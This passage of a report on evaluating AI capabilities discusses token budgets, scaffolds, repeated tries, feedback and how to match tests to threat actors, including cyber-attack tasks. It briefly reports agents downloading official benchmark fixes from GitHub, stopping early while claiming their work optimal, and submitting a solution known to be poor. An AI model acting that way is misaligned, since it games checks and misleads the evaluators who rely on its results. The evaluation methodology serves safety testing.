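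A direct way to check whether an agent lacked ability or just time is to relax the limit and run the test again. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write new training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model, and normally allows 45 minutes. One agent scored 0.31, 0.18 and 0.06 on the three parts of the benchmark. When it was given 180 minutes, the part where it had scored 0.06 improved most, and the part where it had scored 0.18 became its best. The extra time mostly helped the agent get the difficulty right, because it could learn how hard a draft task was only by running the other model on it, and then had to adjust the draft and try again.

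AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can test their own work, as they can with code, exploits and much of mathematics. HealthBench questions offer nothing comparable to run or check, which may be why more tokens didn't help there. But McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, and that or the automated marking may partly explain the flat curve.

### What newer models do with a large budget

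When a newer model beats an older one, it may be solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which rules out most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within reach.

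Suppose an older model can solve 40 of 100 tasks and succeeds on those half the time, so it scores 20%. A newer model that can solve 60 and succeeds on those 70% of the time scores 42%, even if it needs the same number of tokens per solution.

Most of the progress in the data came from reach and reliability. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, including the hacking challenges, and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens on four benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Efficiency is hard to compare fairly because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, but the pattern was much the same on tasks that every model could solve. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

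A small fixed token budget would track progress well if new models mainly did the same work with fewer tokens. But it misses much of the progress when new models mainly solve tasks that take a lot of tokens, and it may miss more with each generation.

Large default settings can mislead in the other direction. In *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), an interview on the podcast No Priors, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown describes the launch of GPT-5.5. It beat GPT-5.4 by only a few percentage points on the published benchmarks, and people doubted that it was much better. But GPT-5.4 used considerably more thinking time at its highest setting. According to Brown, GPT-5.5 was far ahead when both models had the same thinking time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range, which would reveal both kinds of improvement.

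### Hacking tasks and the time horizon

The evidence for large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Older models tended to level off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and some took close to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

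With a cap of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But a good estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks come to about $3,550 per model.

Success rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the budget. AISI's later post offers an explanation: longer tasks need more tokens, so each increase in the budget brings another group of tasks within range. Its researchers took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of their own, and compared the time a skilled person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The relationship is a power law:

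tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Suppose a one-hour task takes at least 1 million tokens to solve, and this minimum grows with task length raised to the power b. A 16-hour task would then take at least 7 million tokens if b is 0.7 and 16 million if b is 1. A cap of 10 million tokens might therefore be just enough for the task or make it impossible, however capable the model is.

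This is useful for spotting a budget that is plainly too small, but it gives only a minimum. The data describe the luckiest or most efficient run on each task and omit tasks that no agent solved within its cap. The post also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. These rise faster than the formula allows, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute. Evaluators would do better to fit the formula to their own tasks.

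A fixed budget also shortens the time horizon, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. For the strongest models in AISI's data, the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The formula implies that if tokens had been the only obstacle, 20 times as many tokens should have made the horizon at least 20 times as long, but it became about 7 times as long. So either longer tasks are also harder in other ways, or agents need many more tokens than the minimum to succeed 80% of the time.

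The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI also estimates that horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months, but that figure uses the smaller budget and covers models released since late 2024. The two estimates cover different periods, so they can't be combined to get a new doubling time.

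The estimates at the large budget are uncertain because a horizon is easiest to estimate when a model fails a good number of tasks, and at 50 million tokens the strongest models fail few. In another post, quoted by METR, AISI reports that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap are so high that time horizons cannot be calculated. The 14-hour estimate and the steeper trend depend on a small number of long tasks, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

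### The case against ever larger budgets

Extra tokens can be very poor value for money even when the score rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points, going from 30% to 50% takes 16 times the original budget, and reaching 70% takes 256 times the original budget.

A line that rises steadily with more tokens doesn't show that the model is using them intelligently. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares the curves of early reasoning models with those in *Large Language Monkeys*, a study that ran models up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. This method also produces steadily rising lines, so it makes a good baseline. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, two independent attempts succeed at least once 19% of the time, so a single attempt of double the length ought to succeed more than 19% of the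 time. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that coding agents at first improve faster than independent attempts would, but fall behind them as sessions grow towards 100 million tokens. This may be partly because a long history makes agents behave worse. In one of the paper's own examples, agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue.

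In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for diminishing returns to inference tokens in published scores for many models. The question matters because developers could get around proposed regulatory limits on training compute if inference were a good substitute. In every half-year period, the scores of the best models levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget.

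Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, to compensate. In the example behind this estimate, the models with more training needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and those with a tenth as much training needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, but both figures fall within the range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that earlier researchers estimated. This tradeoff also depends on the task. When Ruiloba Portilla compared two versions of gpt-oss, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller on a scientific programming benchmark, while the smaller gained more on an easier one.

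So a weak model with a very large budget is a poor substitute for a strong one. This is more reassuring about old models than new ones, because the number of tokens a model can use before its performance levels off has generally grown over time. The data also come mainly from question-and-answer benchmarks and compare different models rather than varying one model's budget. They don't conflict with AISI's results on hacking, where agents can test each step. There, each extra token also helped less, but performance was still improving at the largest budgets tested.

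Another objection is that token use often rises only because the tasks are longer. A person also needs more hours to build a program than to fix a bug, and that isn't a sign of diminishing returns. On this view, the agent's cost should be compared with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an agent spends $1 on a job that would take a person one hour at $100 an hour, and $10 on a job that would take ten hours. In both cases it costs 1% as much as the person. If it needs $500 for the ten-hour job, it costs 50% as much, which leaves little room for further gains from spending more on tokens before hiring the person becomes cheaper.

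AISI's hacking budgets are still very small by this standard. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, 14 hours of skilled work cost $2,100, and even the most expensive attempt, at $60, cost less than 3% of that. If performance is still rising at 50 million tokens, an evaluator has little financial reason to stop there, even though that is 20 times the usual budget of 2.5 million. The comparison is less useful for estimating what a threat actor would spend, because many threat actors can't hire a skilled hacker at any wage.

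### Budgets of hundreds or thousands of dollars

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives agents larger budgets for larger tasks, whereas other programming benchmarks often limit spending to between $1 and $10, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. In each *MirrorCode* task, an agent must rebuild a program without its source code. The agent passes if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, including some it has never seen.

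Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its version failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost $12,000 to $102,000. With a $10 limit, the model would almost certainly have failed, and the benchmark would have recorded that it couldn't do work of this size. One run on a larger program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

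Models have probably seen the original source code of these public programs in training, which could inflate the scores. But they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of memorising, and failed on some they did show signs of memorising. The budget also differs between versions of the benchmark. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while the original paper had no time limit but allowed only 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs. A 19-day run like the one above would exceed the leaderboard's time limit. Epoch AI warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

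The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős, who posed it in 1946, conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. After checking the proof, the company reran its models on the problem with varying amounts of compute and plotted how often they succeeded.

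*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) compares an OpenAI curve of this kind with what independent attempts would achieve, and concludes that longer reasoning does better. Rybin also estimates the cost of the solution. OpenAI published a 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. If each page stands for 20 pages of the original, the model wrote at most 2 million tokens, which would cost up to $100 at $50 per million, or up to $540 at the $270 per million that Rybin gives for GPT-5.5 Pro. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate covers only the attempt that worked. If one attempt in 20 succeeded, the expected cost of a solution would be 20 times as high.

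The case is a warning for evaluators because, for perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, a model did something its developers could not have predicted from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. In the No Priors interview, Brown says GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture with enough compute and a suitable scaffold. But OpenAI chose the problem for its curve because a model had already solved it, so the curve doesn't show how many other open problems a model could solve with the same budget.

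In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none. The models also had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and doing so can cost more than finding the argument. Because only one budget was tested, we can't tell whether $3,000 per problem would have achieved much more. Testing that could cost up to $204,000 per model.

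### Where to set the cap

Irregular's suggestion is to calculate the cost per success at several budgets and look for the lowest point. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, the agent wastes money on attempts that went wrong long ago. The table shows an invented example in which every attempt uses its full budget:

| Budget per attempt (tokens) | Success rate | Tokens per success |
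|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 200 million |
| 5 million | 10% | 50 million |
| 10 million | 25% | 40 million |
| 20 million | 30% | 67 million |
| 50 million | 36% | 139 million |

In this example, the cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens. AISI recommends finding this point to avoid overspending, and it is a good guide to what an economical user would do. But it is a poor place to stop a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the success rate is 11 percentage points higher at 50 million tokens. A threat actor who needs only one success against a valuable target would pay three and a half times as much per success.

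For that purpose, the evaluator should keep raising the cap until either the plateau test gives a low result based on enough attempts or the money runs out. This costs less than it seems, because the evaluator only needs to continue the failed attempts and can resume them from where they stopped. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which it would identify by checking whether more compute still makes new tasks solvable.

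Brown doubts that evaluators can wait for a plateau, since some models can now work productively for weeks. He proposes testing up to a fixed budget and projecting the rest of the curve, but acknowledges that there has been little research on how to do this. Projections quickly become uncertain. In the earlier example of an agent that went from 40% to 43%, the last 3 points would come from 15 of 500 attempts. Chance alone could easily make that 11 or 19, so a projection to 1 billion tokens would range from about 58% to 68%, even if the line stayed straight. An evaluator can test the projection by continuing a random sample of the failed attempts to 100 million tokens and comparing the result with the projected 53%.

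## Choosing the scaffold, the number of tries and the feedback

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and number of tokens and still get different scores. One may let the model run code while the other doesn't. One may accept a single answer while the other accepts fifty and tells the model after each whether it was right.

### Inside the agent loop

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a version of the agent loop in which the model reasons, takes one action, sees the result and chooses again. The model retains nothing between calls, so its only information about the attempt is the history that the scaffold sends each time. McFadyen and colleagues kept long attempts going by context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary. Compaction loses detail, so the agent may retry a failed fix if the summary leaves out that it failed.

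Tools determine what the model can find out and check. With Python, it can test a formula on small cases before relying on it. With internet access, it can also look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs on SWE-Bench Verified because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

Resubmission lets the agent continue after its first answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. After each one, a standard message invited the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different.

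### Repeated tries and the average that misleads

If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability of solving a task at least once in k tries, averaged over all tasks. An easy mistake is to put the average success rate into the formula instead of each task's own rate.

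Take two agents that both succeed on 5% of tries. The first has a 5% chance on every task, so 50 tries solve 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92% of tasks. The second always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, so 50 tries still solve 5%. An evaluator who has only the average can't tell these agents apart, but counting successes on each task does so quickly. With ten tries at each of 100 tasks, the expected results are:

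| Successes in ten tries | Tasks, first agent | Tasks, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95 |
| 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 to 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

Real agents fall somewhere in between, and their ranking can change with the number of tries. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three tasks. One agent's chances of solving them on a single try are 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another's are 5%, 10% and 25%. The first agent averages 53% on a single try and the second 13%. After 20 tries, the second has solved 84% on average and the first 67%, because the first has only about a 2% chance of solving its hardest task in that many tries.

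To estimate pass@k for one task from N recorded tries with c successes, evaluators use

1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of N. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, this is the chance that k tries drawn at random from the record include a success. If an agent succeeded once in ten tries, the estimate for five tries is 50%, since half of all sets of five include the success. Putting 10% into the simple formula gives 41%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

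The estimate works only up to the number of tries on record. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the curve beyond that depends on how success rates vary across tasks. The chance of failing every try shrinks exponentially on any one task, but the average over tasks can shrink much more slowly because the hardest tasks remain unsolved. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k tries is 1 ÷ (k + 1). That leaves 10% unsolved after nine tries, compared with 0.2% if every task had a 50% success rate.

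So the result at large k depends on the tasks with very low success rates, and a few tries give almost no information about those rates. If a model fails all ten tries at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row. An evaluator who tries a dangerous task five times and sees no success has learned little about whether an attacker who can try it a hundred times would succeed.

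The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) calls having a perfect verifier. If a marking program accepts 1% of incorrect answers, an agent that can never solve a task still has a 39% chance of passing within 50 tries. McFadyen and colleagues checked the model that marked Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models. The marking model had accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers, which could inflate a score over ten tries by at most half a percentage point.

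Marking on HealthBench was much less accurate. About 17% of the marks that McFadyen and colleagues checked were more than 0.2 too high on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and about as many were more than 0.2 too low. They argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of a score that credits the best of several answers, because the highest mark is more likely to be one that is too high.

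### Answering again, with and without feedback

Repeated submissions within one attempt aren't independent tries, because the agent can build on what it has already done. McFadyen and colleagues measured how far the success rate rose between the first submission and the end of the attempt. Averaged over both feedback conditions, the gain ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam:

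| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

Feedback raised the eventual success rate significantly only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, models mostly submitted a long series of short answers, and feedback prompted them to keep going. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by working through the options. On TerminalBench, the main descriptive difference was the number of submissions, because feedback seems to help a model decide when to change its approach.

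The gains without feedback may overstate what a user would get, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct repair once they had found it, but on HealthBench they often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggests that having a language model choose among the submissions could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks. A score obtained that way would be closer to what a user gets.

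Oracle feedback is realistic for exploits and for formal proofs, which a program can check. But a novice would need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether a protocol works, so telling the model which protocol is right would overstate its capability.

Many cases fall in between. An attacker can test an exploit freely on a private copy of the target, but a failed attempt on the real network may alert its owner. Evaluators can imitate this by allowing only a few submissions with feedback. Automatic software tests also don't fully establish whether a repair is acceptable. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests of SWE-Bench Verified. Feedback from those tests is realistic if the agent only has to pass them, but only partly realistic if it has to satisfy a maintainer.

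### One long attempt or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens can pay for one attempt of that length or ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's cap, counting the ten attempts as a success if any of them succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
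| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The model answers the questions in the first two benchmarks without tools, so a new attempt loses little and may avoid an earlier mistake. On the other three, the agent works in an environment that keeps its files and results. Ten short attempts would each have to explore the same program again, and they help only once each has enough tokens to make progress.

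The comparison probably favours the short attempts. Most long attempts without feedback ended when the model repeated its answer, well before the budget ran out, so one long attempt often used fewer tokens than the ten short ones it was compared with. HealthBench's large gain may also be partly due to the marking errors. A user benefits from ten attempts only if they can pick out the right one. Majority voting, which doesn't require the user to do this, did not improve gpt-oss's results on multiple-choice questions.

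On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. For a strong model on a task with tools, an evaluator should first make each attempt long, then run as many as the budget allows.

### Do better scaffolds give higher scores?

METR normally measures time horizons with ReAct or with Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold. Before every action in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions and several rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's scaffold is "almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex", the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. A reply from METR's side in the comments says METR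 had tested both.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. METR resampled the data many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR at first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt, and the curve for Claude Code was still rising at that limit. Raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the horizon. Judging from the transcripts, a better explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks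 that prompting the models not to give up early could moderately improve both products. It also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex. It doubts that this would have more than doubled the horizon, though even a doubling would be a large gain.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds (which they and many others call harnesses), then repeated the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run. On the larger set of 447 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. No scaffold was consistently best. Costs differed more. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model, but under 10% more for others.

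Other researchers report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the gap between the best and worst of seven scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a Qwen model. The scaffold can also change how models rank. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on TerminalBench in one scaffold and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points.

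Some of the disagreement is due to chance. The best and worst scores among seven scaffolds will differ by more than the scores of two scaffolds chosen in advance, even if all seven are equally good, and many published gaps come from single runs. But chance can't explain a gap of 39 points. The largest gaps seem to come from particular models and scaffolds that work badly together. Liu and Han found that OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit the length limit. But with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led the simplest scaffold by 14 points.

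Repeated tries can hide a scaffold's weakness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 long AI research tasks in three scaffold settings. Each model's best-of-three score differed by no more than 0.035 between settings. The average of three runs depended more on the scaffold, with Kimi K2.7-Code scoring up to 0.055 higher in its own scaffold than in Claude Code. The scaffold mainly affected how consistent the runs were.

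Adding features to a scaffold doesn't reliably improve performance. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can perform nearly as well as a full one. Running a sample of tasks in two or three scaffolds, with at least one repeat, is more useful to an evaluator than spending months perfecting one scaffold. If scores differ more between scaffolds than between repeats, the failed transcripts will often show a fixable fault. When the aim is to find the most a model can do, each model should have its own best scaffold. The evaluator should confirm that choice on new tasks, because the top score in a noisy comparison is partly due to luck.

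### Expressing the gain as training compute

In 2023, when long agent runs were still uncommon, Davidson, Denain and colleagues used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to measure improvements from prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*). If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with C′ would without it, the gain is C′ ÷ C. A scaffold that lets a model match one trained with five times the compute has a gain of 5.

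A survey of published results found that most of the techniques it covered improved performance more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would. For example, GPT-3.5 running in LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming benchmark. GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much training compute, so LATS was worth more than a 10-fold increase, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute. Another technique trained a model to rate 100 candidate answers and submitted the one it rated highest. On a math benchmark, this was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, and it used about 200 times as much inference compute.

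The unit is easy to understand, but it can give very different results on different benchmarks. One rough estimate for fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers gave a gain of 5 on one math benchmark and 1,700 on another. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high, and warned that a large gain may only mean that extra training does little for that benchmark. Their estimates also left out human labour. Still, they showed that people who can't afford to train a leading model could improve one cheaply, and they proposed applying safeguards somewhat below the level of capability thought to be dangerous.

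Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applied the same measure to early reasoning models and put the gain at around 10, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. Epoch compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to its presumed predecessor and attributed about half the gain to the new training and half to longer reasoning. Toby Ord reanalysed the same pair of models and argues that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. The two effects are hard to separate because the new training also made the model write two to three times as much without extended thinking. Score curves avoid part of this problem because they show the effect of extra tokens directly, without converting it into hypothetical training.

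### The evaluators' own time

Davidson and colleagues didn't count the cost of engineering time, and the evidence on how much that time improves performance is indirect. In one case cited by Liu and Han, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In another, 35 successive releases of a scaffold brought no significant improvement on a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use. Early work that makes the tools function can therefore raise scores a lot, while later refinement may not raise them at all. However, Project Naptime's success with GPT-4 Turbo shows that specialised tools can still produce a second large improvement.

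Suppose an engineer raises the score on a set of practice tasks from 20% to 45% in the first week, mostly by repairing a file editor and clarifying the answer format. The next three weeks bring it to 52%, 55% and 56%. At $150 an hour, each 40-hour week costs $6,000, so each percentage point costs $240 in the first week and $6,000 in the fourth. The evaluator could instead spend the fourth week's $6,000 on 600 hacking attempts, at AISI's average of $10 each. That is enough for 59 tries at each of ten unsolved tasks, which could rule out a 5% success rate on each of them.

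The engineer couldn't be sure that the fourth week had helped. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and even 445 tasks can miss a difference of 5 points. Reading transcripts of failed attempts is a better guide than comparing scores.

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines sort the failures in those transcripts by how easily somebody could fix them:

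- Spurious failures have a simple remedy that works on nearly any task. The scaffold may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused. Evaluators should correct all of these, including any that first appear in the final test.
- Real failures have no obvious remedy, as when the model misunderstands a difficult concept. Evaluators should try to reduce them on practice tasks, but leave those that remain in the final test.
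- Tradeoffs have a remedy that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Checking every step prevents mistakes but may use up the tokens. Evaluators can correct these everywhere, or make a reasonable effort on the practice tasks and then count the rest as real.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can stop working on the practice tasks once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. They can also stop after dealing with the five most important types if new ones keep emerging. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and hadn't tested them. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final test suggests overfitting. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may point to a crashing tool or an ambiguous instruction.

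Weeks spent on a scaffold can't be spent on other evaluation work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its newly enlarged task suite was already nearly saturated. No scaffold can reveal more ability on tasks the model already solves, so an engineer at METR would do more good by building harder tasks. Scaffold work also loses value with each model release, because a scaffold that suits one model may not suit the next. An evaluator with four weeks might spend one on making the tools work, another on failures in the transcripts, and the other two on new tasks and more attempts.

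METR's guidelines also suggest asking another team to try to improve the result. If the second team raises the score by 15 points in three days, the first team stopped too soon. If it finds no improvements, that is some evidence that no easy ones remain, though it doesn't show what a specialist could achieve in six months. The evaluator should report the hours both teams spent, just as they report tokens.

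## Matching the test to the resources of a threat actor

Evaluators need to know which threat actor they are worried about to decide how long to run a model, how much engineering to put into its scaffold and whether to fine-tune it. A test that uses only the resources of a curious student is weak evidence of what an intelligence service could do with the model. But if only an intelligence service could repeat the test, the result gives little evidence of how many people could cause the harm.

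### From a threat actor to test settings

Money for inference sets the token budget. Skill at building scaffolds sets how many hours of engineering the evaluator should put in, and ability to fine-tune sets how much training the model gets before the test. The weeks available limit how long one attempt can run. The table shows what this might mean for three threat actors. The $10 million is Noam Brown's figure, and the other amounts are assumptions that an evaluator would have to replace:

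| | Novice with an API account | Funded criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for inference | $100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Scaffold | A finished product, unmodified | A public scaffold that a few engineers adapt | One that a specialist team builds for the purpose |
| Fine-tuning | None | Hundreds of good examples | Reinforcement learning with specialist data |
| Time | Two weeks | Three months | A year or more |
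| Developer's safeguards during the test | On | Off, if the group could plausibly get round them | Off |

The adversary in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, with a seven-figure computing budget, falls between the last two columns.

Testers can easily make the novice too weak. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* argues that adversaries can greatly improve an AI hacking agent with minimal resources, so testing the agent only as released gives an incomplete assessment. A novice can also download a scaffold or a retrained open model that someone more skilled has published. The test settings for a novice should therefore include whatever is freely available on the day of the test.

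Separate runs at low budgets are worthwhile even when the evaluator can afford high ones. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, while scores at low budgets indicate how accessible a capability is. For some harms, the low-budget results are enough to judge the threat. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated the computing needed for disinformation botnets, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and found that nearly all of them could easily run on consumer hardware.

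The time a threat actor has also limits how much it can spend on one agent. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 on a simulated network that AISI tested in November 2026. That is about $11 an hour, or $8,000 a month for one agent running continuously. At that rate, a criminal group with $100,000 could run about four agents for three months. A state that wanted to spend $10 million in a month would need about 1,300 agents running in parallel. Because it couldn't spend that much on one long attempt, the evaluator should measure how much parallel attempts add as well as how much longer ones add.

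### Brown's argument and the objections to it

In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) calls current safety evaluations "broken" because they typically run on less than $100, while a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference. In the No Priors interview, he attributes the problem to developers having written many of their frameworks for deciding on releases around the time of ChatGPT, when the budget hardly mattered. GPT-3 couldn't do much more with $10 million than with $10. A current model can do far more with $10,000 than with $10, but most frameworks don't specify what budget to use when judging it.

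Brown proposes projecting score curves to budgets that evaluators can't afford. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, he adds that developers should update their frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". He also thinks a few very expensive runs can show what will soon be cheap, which would give people time to prepare.

His $100 figure is probably the cost of a single attempt, since AISI's full suite of hacking challenges costs thousands of dollars per model. His $10 million figure is everything a state might spend, which could pay for 100,000 attempts at $100 each. Evaluators therefore need to compare either costs per attempt or total costs, without mixing the two.

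The obvious objection is cost, since spending $10 million on each of five attempts at 71 tasks would come to $3.55 billion per model. Even at far smaller budgets, tests of security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more compute, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Outside testers also often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limits, which a larger grant would not raise.

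Delay is harder to avoid. Brown concedes that the only way to be sure what an agent will do after a month is to run it for a month. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. But a long run can continue after release, and an attacker who gets access on release day also has to wait a month for the result of a month's work. An evaluator who started a week earlier will see the result a week earlier. The developer can then tighten its safeguards, though this doesn't help once the weights are public.

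A state could also spend the money on staff. At the $300,000 salary that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, $10 million pays 33 people for a year. A model that can do no more than those people adds little to a state that already employs them, but it could add a great deal to a criminal group that could never recruit them. A model's success with a state's budget is therefore most worrying if it exceeds what the state's own staff could do, or if its price is likely to fall.

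### Projecting across five tenfold steps

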